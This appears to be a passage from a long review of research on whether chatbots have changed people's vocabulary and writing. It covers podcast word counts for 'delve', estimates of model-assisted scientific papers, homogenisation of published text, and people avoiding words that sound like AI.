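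Yakura and colleagues use a program to judge whether each episode is spontaneous, based on 12 and a half minutes from its middle. Their word counts, however, appear to cover whole episodes, which average about 54 minutes. An otherwise unscripted episode may open with a line the host copied from ChatGPT, such as "Today we delve into the science of sleep". Because they count episodes that contain a word, this one scripted line would add the episode to the count for "delve".

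At the rates in the 17 podcasts, "delve" would occur in roughly 2.3% of 54-minute episodes before the release and 3.4% afterwards, so about one extra scripted line in every 90 episodes would account for the whole difference. Anderson and colleagues face the same problem and reply that scripted questions and advertisements make up only a small part of each episode, but with words this rare, a small part could be enough to produce the increase. Yakura and colleagues could check this by counting only words from the middle section that their program judged.

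Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were becoming more common in writing before 2022. ChatGPT may have learned them because people increasingly liked them, as people once took up "touch base" and "awesome". Yakura and colleagues reply that the words did not begin to outpace their controls until ChatGPT's release. The way they built the controls weakens that reply, but it still has some force, because a word in steady growth should have kept pace with controls that had been growing at the same rate. They add that their experiment, which randomized the chatbot's words, rules out reverse causation for individuals. It does so for "mug" and "cup", but it can't show why podcasters began to say "boast". ChatGPT may also have sped up the spread of words that were already catching on, much as Stuart-Smith thinks television did with London pronunciations in Glasgow.

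The method assumes that ChatGPT has not changed how often people say the control words. If it has made people say a control word such as "convey" less often, the measured gap is too wide, and if more often, too narrow. Yakura and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but reply that a difference between words ChatGPT favours and words it treats neutrally still reflects its preferences. That is a good defence of the claim that a shift happened, but not of the exact figure of 44%.

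*A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) offers a partial remedy, a statistical technique that can identify the unaffected controls if they are the majority. It would help if ChatGPT had changed only a few of the control words, but not if it had slightly changed most of the vocabulary.

Control words can also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that applying the method without regard to context can produce misleading estimates. "Dose", which makes up a fifth of the control for "delve", probably became more common during the pandemic because of vaccines. Yakura and colleagues found that "vaccine" and "pandemic" were among the words that declined most after 2022. If "dose" also fell, by a hypothetical 30%, the control would drop by about 7%, and a true rise of 34% in "delve" would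 look like 44%. But the rate of "delve" per word spoken in these podcasts also rose about one and a half times with no control. The choice of control words could therefore explain some of the rise, but not most of it.

ChatGPT's release also changed what technology podcasts talk about. Guests who describe a new AI system may well call it "innovative" or say that it has "surpassed" an older one, without having read any chatbot prose. Yakura and colleagues reply that the words ChatGPT favours have no obvious connection with language models. They also note that technical words such as "gpu" and "python" became more common although ChatGPT does not favour them. This reply is convincing for "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", but less so for words used to describe new products. Comparing episodes about AI with episodes about, say, astronomy or sleep would help to show whether the change of subject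 explains the rise in those words.

**Unusual speakers.** Podcast hosts and guests choose to speak in public, and many of them write for a living. Anderson and colleagues picked technology and science shows because the speakers were likely to have encountered chatbot text early. They say the results probably don't hold for speech in general, and they expect that rural sermons would show no change. Yakura and colleagues' collection covers 38,294 shows, half of which contribute five episodes or fewer, so most of the people speaking in 2024 are not those who spoke in 2018. Some of the change could come from different people talking, as it could in the study of 17 shows, where the guests vary. But the rise was the same when Yakura and colleagues removed the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most, so one enthusiastic group of hosts isn't responsible for it.

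None of these studies shows that the people who used chatbots most were the people whose speech changed. Anderson and colleagues say that a strong causal claim would need a long-term study that follows speakers, records how much chatbot text they see and tracks their word choice. No one has published such a study. The podcast data show a change across a population after ChatGPT's release, while the experiment shows that a chatbot can affect a person's language a few minutes later. It is reasonable to think that this short-term effect explains part of the change in podcasts, but this is an inference.

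Podcasts could supply much of the missing evidence. Many hosts have recorded themselves weekly since well before 2022. Researchers could ask a few hundred of them when they began using a chatbot, which one and how often, then compare heavy users with hosts who never used one. If chatbots are the cause, the heavy users' speech should have changed more, and only after they started. This would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because hosts may misremember their habits and early users may differ from others in ways that also affect how they talk.

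A study that counts words would work best for the period when GPT-3.5 dominated. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who wasn't involved in the research, told Scientific American that counting words was the right method for the models of the time. He expects that the differences will become harder to detect as models mature, and that researchers may then have to look at sentence structure and how people present ideas.

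## Has people's own writing changed, or only the text they submit?

Published writing has changed far more than speech since ChatGPT's release. In the 17 podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, combined use of 20 words that chatbots favour rose by only 4%. On recent web pages, combined use of a similar list of 27 words and phrases more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, from about 1,190 to about 2,600 per million words. The lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. The most likely reason is that people can have a chatbot write a web page for them, but not their unplanned answers on a podcast.

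Most of the change in published text therefore probably comes from people inserting chatbot text directly, but some could come from people picking up chatbot habits in their own writing. To find out how much, researchers need either a pattern in the texts that only one of these processes would leave, or writing that people did without a chatbot.

### How far published text has shifted

The web figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. Pew ran 490,000 English-language pages through an open version of Pangram, the detector that Contractor and Reyes used on their students' essays. In a sample from July 2026, it flagged 10% of all pages and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, most of them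 presumably false alarms. In 2026 it flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

On pages published since ChatGPT's release, the words early chatbots favoured had doubled in frequency by early 2024 and have changed little since. Em dashes, however, became twice as common between early 2024 and 2026. A list of such words evidently misses some of the later growth in machine-written text.

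News has changed less. Juzek took the 20 content words that GPT-4.1 mini overuses most in each of 34 languages and compared their frequency in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. These words became 15.1% more common on average, while words that the model and journalists use about equally became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages, by 89% in Romanian and about 25% in English, and fell in the other eight, including Persian, Japanese and Korean. The mix of news sites in the collection varies from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this, so the figures for single languages are less reliable than the average.

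The largest shifts are in scientific papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak analysed 1.2 million open-access papers in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). Saad and Ting analysed 207,111 papers in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026). *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) cover two smaller fields.

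| Source | Text | Estimated share with a model's help in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, main text | 77% (89% in December) |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 53% (68% in December) |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers, main text | 54% (up to 80% on other assumptions) |
| *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* | Korean-language abstracts | 42% (72% in 2026) |
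| *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | Engineering abstracts | 19% |

The estimates vary partly because the texts differ. Authors have many more chances to use a chatbot in a whole paper than in an abstract, and fields differ in how quickly they adopt new tools. The method also matters a great deal. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that estimated the machine-assisted share of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimate was 35% and the other 18%, because the studies used different prompts and models to produce their samples of machine writing.

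### How researchers estimate the machine's share

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid that problem by not generating any machine text. For a given word, let *q* be the share of texts that contain it and *p* the share that would have contained it if chatbots didn't exist. Let β be the share of texts that had a model's help, and *m* the share of those texts that contain the word. Then

*q* = (1 − β)*p* + β*m*

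Researchers can count *q* and estimate *p* by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. They can't observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so

β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. The share of abstracts written with a model's help must then be at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

The word "these" alone gives only a minimum for the share of machine-edited abstracts, because many of them don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count texts with at least one word from a large group. If nearly every machine-assisted text contains one, *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the method came within two percentage points of it.

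Saad and Ting count how many favoured words each paper contains for its length. They assume that each paper is either unassisted or assisted. Papers from before 2020 show how often unassisted authors use the words. For the assisted group, they rely on 392 papers whose authors say they used a model, and which contain the words 2.6 to 6.8 times as often. They then estimate the size of each group from the counts in a given quarter. Authors declare using a model in only 0.81% of the 2025 papers, about one for every 66 that carry a trace of one.

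Detectors such as Pangram instead learn the differences between human and machine writing from examples and then classify each text by itself. The study of engineering abstracts also classifies texts one at a time and describes its result as a conservative estimate.

### Why a high estimate isn't evidence of uptake

The method of Holzwarth and colleagues, like Geng and colleagues' estimate for arXiv, assumes that people's own habits have followed the old trend. If scientists had come to use "these" unaided in 40% of abstracts instead of 33%, the minimum machine-assisted share estimated from the same abstracts would be 17% (0.10/0.60) instead of 25%.

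Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that some people may copy the words that models favor, consciously or subconsciously, while others deliberately avoid them, and that nobody knows which tendency is stronger. They believe both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of editing with a model. They note in support that their estimates broadly agree with surveys, including one from 2025 in which more than 70% of researchers said they used a model for help with writing. This agreement supports the claim that many scientists use chatbots, but those scientists may also have changed how they write without one.

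Saad and Ting also acknowledge that nobody can observe how often unassisted astronomers would use these words today. They project the earlier rate forward in three ways, so their estimate for 2025 ranges from 54% to about 80%. Detectors have a similar weakness, because they could flag a text that someone wrote alone after learning to write like a chatbot.

### One collection, two explanations

Suppose that a university has 1,000 essays from 2021 and 1,000 from 2026, all of the same length. The 2021 essays contain an average of four words from a list of chatbot favourites, and the 2026 essays contain an average of six. There are two simple explanations:

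- A quarter of the 2026 students had a chatbot edit their essays, which now contain 12 of the words on average. The other students write as students did in 2021. The average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6.
- Nobody used a chatbot, but every student has picked up the habit of using these words half as often again, so all the essays average six.

The averages are identical, but the favoured words are spread differently among the essays. The table shows how many essays would contain each number of favoured words if the words appeared at random around each group's average.

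| Favoured words in the essay | 2021 | 2026, a quarter edited by a chatbot | 2026, every student changed slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 238 | 179 | 62 |
| 3–6 | 651 | 500 | 544 |
| 7–10 | 108 | 156 | 351 |
| 11 or more | 3 | 165 | 43 |

If a minority of students used a chatbot, most essays look as they did in 2021 and a new group has very high counts. If every student's own writing changed, few essays have very high counts, but essays with hardly any of the words become rare. The low end of the table is especially useful because a student who pasted in a chatbot's paragraph can't affect the count in someone else's essay.

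Real collections of essays are harder to interpret. Some people have always used "crucial" far more than others, so the groups overlap more than they do in this example. The contrast also fades as chatbot use spreads. If every student asked a chatbot for light polishing, all the essays would shift slightly, just as they would if the students' own habits had changed. And if only the heaviest chatbot users had picked up the words, their unaided essays could form a separate group with high counts. The spread across documents can show whether a change is concentrated or general, but finding its cause requires knowing how the essays were written.

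Few existing studies allow even this test. Juzek's news collection consists of shuffled single sentences, with no record of which article each came from. Saad and Ting have counts for every paper, but they assume two groups and estimate their sizes, so their result doesn't show that two groups explain the counts better than a general shift would.

Other comparisons do suggest that editing accounts for much of the change. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of the 2025 papers from South Korea had a model's help, compared with 28% of those from the UK. Scientists in both countries read the same journals, so if reading had caused the change, British papers should have changed about as much. However, people writing in a second language may learn more from what they read, so reading could still explain some of the difference. Korean journals provide a better comparison, because many print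 an abstract in both languages. Model vocabulary began to appear in the English abstracts a year earlier than in the Korean abstracts of the same set of articles. This would happen if authors first used chatbots to produce their English, but it could also happen if they picked up the new vocabulary only in English.

The evidence from different sections of papers is mixed. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that a model helped with 68% of excerpts from the discussion sections of biomedical papers in December 2025, but only 32% of equally long excerpts from methods sections. People presumably have the same writing habits in every section, so the gap suggests that they use chatbots selectively. But methods sections follow fixed formulas and may leave less room for new words. In astronomy papers, Saad and Ting found that the words chatbots favour became more common by a similar factor in every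 section.

### Has writing become more alike?

Homogenisation has to be measured separately from the spread of favoured words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, measures it directly and covers more than 880,000 texts. Its best-known result is that the variance in writing complexity across texts falls by 21 to 50% when a model polishes them.

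That figure comes from an experiment in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. In their main table, which covers two instructions ("rephrase" and "fix the grammar"), the variance fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and collection. In the other, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, it rose by 23%. These changes can't reflect a change in anyone's writing habits, because the writers had finished before the models rewrote their texts. The experiment shows how much more alike published writing would become if everyone had a model rewrite it.

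Sourati and colleagues also tracked Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts month by month. After ChatGPT's release, the variance among texts declined in all three. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, but the decline became nearly three times as steep. For stories and abstracts, but not local news, the share of texts that a detector attributed to machines in earlier months helped to predict later variance. The result for stories is less solid because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month in a series of only 83. These trends show that published texts became more alike and that chatbots probably contributed, but they don't show whether people's own writing changed or whether they only used chatbots to edit it.

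Other studies found no loss of variety. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared roughly 30,000 English news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Chatbot-favoured words rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of content words, but vocabulary was more varied on one of three measures and no less varied on the other two. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, studied all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary within papers was about 19% more varied in 2024–2026 than in the three years before.

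These results mostly measure variety within each text, so they are compatible with Sourati and colleagues' findings. A chatbot that replaces a repeated "important" with "crucial" and "pivotal" makes an essay more varied, but if it makes the same replacements in everyone's essays, the essays also become more alike. Kosch and colleagues' one measure of similarity between papers is the share of four-word sequences that occur in more than one paper. That share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and dropped back to 0.39% in 2026, so the convergence was small and possibly temporary.

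Kosch and colleagues argue that the move towards longer words began around 2021, before any author could have used ChatGPT, and that chatbots only sped it up. But most of the change in their yearly figures came later. The typical paper's average word length was 5.3 letters in 2020, 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. The 2024 papers, submitted in September 2023, were the first that ChatGPT could have affected. CHI also nearly tripled in size over this period, and many of the additional papers came from new authors. Kosch and colleagues didn't compare the same people before and after ChatGPT, which would have shown how much of the change came from the newcomers.

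### What happens to a writer's own style when a model helps

Controlled studies show what a text loses when a model helps write it. In the main experiment of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 native English speakers wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 27 had it write much of the essay, and 28 used it lightly or not at all.

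When software compared the meaning of the essays, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, away from those of people who wrote without a chatbot. They were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position. The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as everyone else. The light users' essays were spread out much like those of people who had no chatbot. So having a chatbot available didn't make people's content noticeably more like the chatbot's unless it also wrote the text. The comparison gives little evidence about wording, and people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

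The researchers also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using the feedback a human expert had given at the time. They compared the mix of words before and after revision on a scale where 0 means no change. The students' own revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the mix least of the three models, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Sourati and colleagues, however, report that rewriting kept the meaning almost intact, with 87% of the similarity scores above 0.95. The essay study gave its models expert feedback, which invites changes to the argument, but it found shifts in meaning even when models were told to correct only the grammar.

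Editing can remove traces of a writer's first language. A Japanese scientist writing in English may use "the" less than an Italian one, for example, because Japanese has no articles. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two language models to guess an author's first language from a scientific abstract, choosing among American English, British English and six other languages. They tested the models on 400 abstracts from each of three periods. The scores in the table combine how often a model's guesses were right with the share of each language's writers it identified. A perfect score is 1.

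| Model that guessed | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The main drop in scores came before ChatGPT, around the time machine translation improved greatly. The further decline after 2022 is small enough to be due to chance. When Utami and Sasano had three models rewrite the same abstracts, the scores fell by 0.15 to 0.35, and even the smallest fall was larger than the difference between any two neighbouring periods. Rewriting by a model could therefore erase far more of authors' linguistic background than has disappeared from published abstracts since 2022.

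Utami and Sasano treat the rewriting result as an upper limit, because real authors don't have every abstract fully rewritten. Their data could easily miss a smaller effect. If a quarter of authors had their abstracts fully rewritten, and each rewrite lowered the score by about 0.2, the average would fall by only 0.05, which is too small to detect reliably with 400 abstracts per period. The language labels are also educated guesses based on authors' names and affiliations. Chinese authors were as easy to identify after 2022 as before, so the loss isn't universal.

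### Writing without a chatbot

Student work seems a natural place to look for writing done without a model. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,619 reports from one American university course, written between 2021 and 2025 by students choosing from the same four topics. The reports became more like model-written text, especially in the first and last fifths, which are mostly introductions and conclusions. Colando and colleagues also describe a British study of 4,820 psychology reports, in which Mak and Walasek found that the use of eight words that models favour rose sharply between 2023 and 2024.

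The students wrote these reports as coursework, with easy access to chatbots. The instructions for the American reports required students to use their own words, but nobody watched them write. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) has the same problem with essays from a free online course. Answers grew longer and their vocabulary less varied after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers couldn't confirm that students had used it.

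Supervised or handwritten exams and essays written in class would be much better evidence. No published study seems to have compared such writing from before and after 2022. In 2025, Fitterer and colleagues still recommended comparing writing from a controlled setting with writing from before language models. The closest existing evidence is the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which essays that students wrote unaided a week after a session with ChatGPT looked no more machine-written than other students' essays. But the experiment had no essays from before ChatGPT for comparison.

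To distinguish a 10% rise in the use of 20 favoured words from chance, an exam study would need roughly 7,500 essays of 500 words from before ChatGPT and as many from after it. This assumes that pupils use the words about 214 times per million words, the rate in the podcasts before 2022, so that nearly 4 million words from each period would contain the 800 or so uses needed. The study would need more essays if pupils tend to repeat a word once they have used it. Examination boards mark that many scripts every year, though somebody would have to transcribe the handwriting. Pupils may also memorise model answers that a chatbot wrote for them, but questions they couldn't have prepared for would reduce that risk.

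Only around half of American adults say they use chatbots, so people who don't are another possible source. With permission, researchers could collect their emails or diaries from before and after 2022 and compare them with the unaided writing of regular users. No such comparison seems to exist either. The 12 people in the money-and-happiness experiment who refused to have a model write any of their essay can't be used for this, because each wrote only one essay and the experiment didn't establish whether they used chatbots in everyday life.

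## Do people drop words that have come to sound like a chatbot?

Podcasters' use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and by early 2026 they were saying it less than they probably would have if ChatGPT had never existed. By then many people knew it as a typical ChatGPT word. People who learn that a word sounds like a chatbot may stop saying it, even if they didn't pick it up from one.

### How a word gets a reputation

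*Enregisterment* is the process by which people come to publicly recognise a form as the mark of a type of speaker. In *The social life of cultural value*, the anthropologist Agha (2003) traces this process for Received Pronunciation, the "posh" accent of British English. English had no widely recognised standard pronunciation in the seventeenth century, but by the end of the nineteenth, people saw this accent as a requirement for senior posts in government and the army. Agha attributes the change to the circulation of talk about speech, which today includes newspaper columns, novels and cartoons. By some estimates only 3% of Britons fully command the accent, but almost everyone in Britain recognises it.

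Chatbot prose can gain a reputation in the same way. A person who has never used ChatGPT can learn from a joke that "delve" sounds like AI. The reputation may also be inaccurate, just as many Britons are wrong about what Received Pronunciation sounds like.

The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert argued in 2008 that a linguistic form has a range of related social meanings, and that the situation helps determine which one listeners hear. An American who pronounces the "t" in "water" very clearly may sound educated, careful or prissy. Similarly, "delve" might sound scholarly in a lecture and machine-made in an email. Han suggests that AI-associated words could come to sound "polished" or "professional" as well as "generic" or "inauthentic", so people won't necessarily avoid words they recognize as typical of AI.

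Accommodation includes shifting one's speech away from a partner's as well as towards it. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe a 1977 experiment by Richard Bourhis and Howard Giles with people who were learning Welsh and valued their Welsh identity. The learners answered survey questions in English from an interviewer with a very English accent, who at one point asked why they were learning a "dying language with a dismal future". When they replied, their Welsh accents were broader than when they had answered a neutral question, and some of them added Welsh words.

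People don't always react like this. In a similar Belgian study, Flemish students switched from English to Flemish only when the experimenter had stressed group membership and the students knew that the French-speaking interviewer was hostile to Flemish goals. Even then, only half switched.

The Welsh learners were distancing themselves from the man who had insulted them. But someone who avoids "delve" is usually talking or writing to other people and cares what they think, so she has less reason to avoid the word when she is alone with the chatbot.

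### The fall of "delve"

Yakura and colleagues estimated how often podcast speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, and compared this control with how often the speakers did say it. The table shows the difference at two points.

| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
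| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Mixed sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

By the end, "delve" was furthest below its control in the mixed sample, at −35% (95% interval −57% to −7%), even though it had never clearly risen there. If that estimate is right, the speakers can't simply have been losing a habit picked up from ChatGPT, and some people who had always said "delve" must have stopped. But Yakura and colleagues chose the control words because their use had followed that of "delve" up to November 2022, and by 2026 it could have drifted for unrelated reasons for more than three years, so the fall from the peak is more certain than the exact distance below the control.

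"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than their controls in science and technology podcasts, even though ChatGPT had favoured them too.

Academic writing changed slightly earlier. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, other researchers published lists of words that suggest a text was written with a language model, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "meticulous". On average, the listed words became less common from April onwards. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, and "is" and "are", which it uses less than people do, kept falling.

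Geng and Trotta think that authors avoided the words that had acquired a bad reputation. "Significant" is so common that it makes nobody suspicious, and the paper that had drawn attention to it was less widely cited than the others. But an author could avoid the listed words without changing her own vocabulary, by deleting a word like "intricate" from a chatbot's draft or telling the chatbot not to use it. Geng and Trotta tried the second method by asking GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using four of the words, which made the words less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

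### Did people avoid the word, or did chatbots stop supplying it?

OpenAI made GPT-4o free in May 2024, at about the time "delve" peaked in podcasts. GPT-4o and later models used the word far less than GPT-3.5 had. Its use in podcasts could therefore have declined because people were reading it less often, even if nobody avoided it for sounding like a chatbot.

Public awareness of "delve" was growing in the same months, so the timing can't show which explanation is right. Yakura and colleagues think OpenAI reacted to the word's reputation. If so, public ridicule could have reduced the word's use both directly and by leading OpenAI to make newer models use it less.

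Han's account helps to separate the explanations. It extends the work of the linguist Salikoko Mufwene, who describes a language as a pool of competing variants from which each speaker selects. Han argues that a model changes how often people meet each variant, while the selection remains theirs. An invented example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose that a speaker chooses between "delve into" and "explore". Let *e* be the share of her encounters that are with "delve into", and let *w* be her willingness to repeat it, where 1 means that she is as willing to repeat it as "explore". Then

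her use of "delve into" = *we* / (*we* + 1 − *e*)

Suppose people use "delve into" 5% of the time, an early chatbot uses it 50% of the time, and a third of the language a person reads or hears comes from the chatbot.

| Situation | *e* | *w* | Her use of "delve into" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| The chatbot favours the word | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| The chatbot still favours it, but she finds it embarrassing | 20% | 0.1 | 2.4% |
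| The chatbot never uses it, and she has no opinion of it | 3.3% | 1 | 3.3% |

Either change can take her below the level where she started, so a real fall below the control wouldn't prove that people avoided the word. But the change in the chatbot affects her this much only because she gets a third of her language from it. If she got a tenth, her use would fall only from 5% to 4.5%. Few podcast speakers could have been getting a third of their language from a chatbot, so avoidance seems the likelier reason for use as much as 35% below the control. However, a word can also decline further as friends stop saying it to one another.

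The other words also offer some evidence of avoidance. Most of ChatGPT's favourite words had returned to ordinary levels in GPT-5. If people had simply followed the model, "boast" and "showcase" should have fallen along with "delve", unless they take longer to fade. Few people outside universities are likely to have heard that "showcase" is seen as a sign of chatbot writing.

Geng and Trotta point out that the decline of words like "delve" in abstracts began before GPT-4o's release, so GPT-4o can't have started it. But GPT-4-turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, could have, since it already used "delve" much less than GPT-3.5.

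People widely treat the em dash as a sign of AI writing, yet *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that em dash use roughly tripled in the discussion sections of papers on medRxiv, an online repository of medical research. In the third quarter of 2025, 23.5% of the papers had at least one there. Standard sections such as funding statements barely changed, so a change in typesetting software is an unlikely cause. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that models overuse the dash because they learned from text full of headings and bullet points, and that the overuse persists when users ask for plain paragraphs. A well-known marker can therefore keep spreading in published text while chatbots keep producing it, but these figures can't show whether people who write without a chatbot have stopped using it.

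To test avoidance directly, researchers could repeat the picture game in which a chatbot said "mug" or "cup", then tell half of the participants that the chatbot's word is a well-known AI habit. If those participants chose the word less often than people who had never used the chatbot, avoidance alone would have pushed its use below the ordinary level.

### How readers judge machine-sounding prose

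People have a reason to avoid chatbot words only if their readers recognise them and think less of the writer. Readers who don't suspect AI use often think more of the writer. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues and then edit a chatbot's paragraphs on the same issues to reflect their own opinions. Another 10,017 people, who weren't told about the AI, rated the paragraphs. Their odds of placing the writer in a higher category of education were 5.3 times as great for the AI-assisted paragraphs, and their odds of taking the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as great.

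In a follow-up, 802 readers each had 20 pence to keep or to entrust to a paragraph's author. The researchers tripled whatever a reader entrusted, and the author could return some of it. Readers entrusted about 1.6 pence more to AI-assisted writers. The writers also showed little urge to remove the chatbot's style, changing its paragraphs only 23% of the time.

Readers who do suspect a chatbot can be harsh. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont, who described AI writing as "soulless" or as the work of someone making no effort. The survey included a conversation in which one person says that ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation, is never acceptable. The other replies that some situations are more complicated, and the first person answers "this feels very chatgpt". Some students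 took this as a comment on the reply's dashes or its balanced tone. Others thought the first person was using the accusation to dismiss an opinion they didn't like.

Morgenstern and colleagues also studied 11,882 cases in which English Wikipedia editors had tagged a page as AI-generated, although three active editors placed 70% of the tags. The students thought neutral, unemotional writing sounded like AI, while the editors suspected enthusiastic or promotional writing. Both groups seem to have suspected a chatbot when the writing didn't suit the setting, since students expect their friends to have feelings about things and an encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral. The same sentence may therefore look suspicious to a friend and normal to an editor, so a writer can't find one style that is safe with both.

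Suspicion of writing that sounds like a chatbot puts some innocent writers at a disadvantage. A student told the researchers that people become suspicious when someone's writing is too good. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 automatic detectors that were right about 96% of human-written texts, but only 76% when the texts were machine translations of human writing. Second-language writers who rely on translation software or formal vocabulary may therefore have the most to gain from dropping words like "delve", even if they learned them from a textbook.

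There is little direct evidence that people change their own writing to avoid suspicion. Morgenstern and colleagues say that while writing their paper they became very conscious of every em dash, every list of three and every use of "highlight" as a verb, but they are one group of researchers immersed in the subject. The declines in abstracts and podcasts involve far more people but don't show why they happened.

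### Three outcomes and four predictions

Han describes three things that can happen to a form that models use unusually often. It can spread without attracting attention and become ordinary, as "showcase" may be doing. It can spread until people recognise it as typical of AI and drop it, as probably happened to "delve". Or it may never spread, because it doesn't suit a community's way of talking or because people are too used to an alternative. Sports podcasts, where use of "delve" never rose, may be an example.

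Because the account allows three outcomes, it could explain almost any result after the fact. Han therefore adds four predictions and says what would count against each.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The more strongly models favour a form, the more people take it up, allowing for topic, type of text and earlier trends | Among people who are known to meet chatbot text, the favoured forms rise no more than others |
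| When an update changes how often a model uses a form, people later shift in the same direction, especially heavy users | People regularly shift before the model does, or heavy users don't shift |
| If a model's language is less varied than people's, long exposure makes people's language more alike | Favoured forms spread, but people's language stays as varied as before |
| Among forms that models favour equally, those that people recognise as AI-like level off, decline or survive only in some kinds of text | Recognition makes no difference once exposure and the model's preferences are taken into account |

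The podcast data fit the first prediction, because the words that ChatGPT favoured most rose most, but nobody measured what the speakers had been reading. The fall in "delve" fits the second, but the word's growing reputation as a chatbot word could also have caused it. Published texts have grown more alike, which fits the third, but researchers can't tell how much of this comes from chatbots editing them. The contrast between "delve" and "showcase" fits the fourth only loosely, because ChatGPT didn't favour them equally.

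To test the fourth prediction properly, researchers need to measure whether people think a word sounds like AI separately from whether they later stop using it. If a word counts as recognisable only because people stopped using it, the prediction can't fail. It would be better to ask a sample of people every few months which words sound like AI to them, and then check whether those words decline faster than others that models use just as heavily.

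### Can people avoid a pattern they haven't noticed?

In the experiment with a Southern American speaker, people avoided the accent's best-known feature but moved towards others. People may likewise drop the best-known chatbot words but keep patterns that nobody talks about. In the picture game, hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's choice of words, so most participants had no reason to avoid them. The continuing fall of "is" and "are" in abstracts also fits this idea, although it probably comes mostly from chatbots editing the text.

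In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote personal texts such as wedding vows and letters of apology. They wrote some alone and, for others, edited a draft by an OpenAI model until it sounded like them. Some participants removed em dashes or words such as "dive". According to software that compares writing styles, editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited drafts still resembled the chatbot's writing more than the person's. They were also more like other participants' edited drafts than like the person's own unaided writing.

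The participants rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. They may have overlooked the remaining traces or not cared about them, and the software may count features that don't matter to people. The texts were also written for invented occasions, so nobody risked embarrassment in front of a real partner or friend.

People may also avoid the wrong things. Giles and colleagues describe experiments in which speakers shifted towards the way they believed their partner talked, regardless of how the partner actually sounded. If avoidance works similarly, people will avoid what they think chatbots sound like, and their idea may be years out of date. For example, someone who still deletes "delve" is avoiding a word that current chatbots hardly use.

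Public lists can bring new patterns to people's attention. Wikipedia's editors maintain a page of signs of AI writing and add to it as they find more. But such lists also help disguise machine text. Morgenstern and colleagues mention Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI agents that uses the Wikipedia page to decide what to remove. As the known signs disappear from chatbot text, readers will see more text whose remaining patterns nobody has described.

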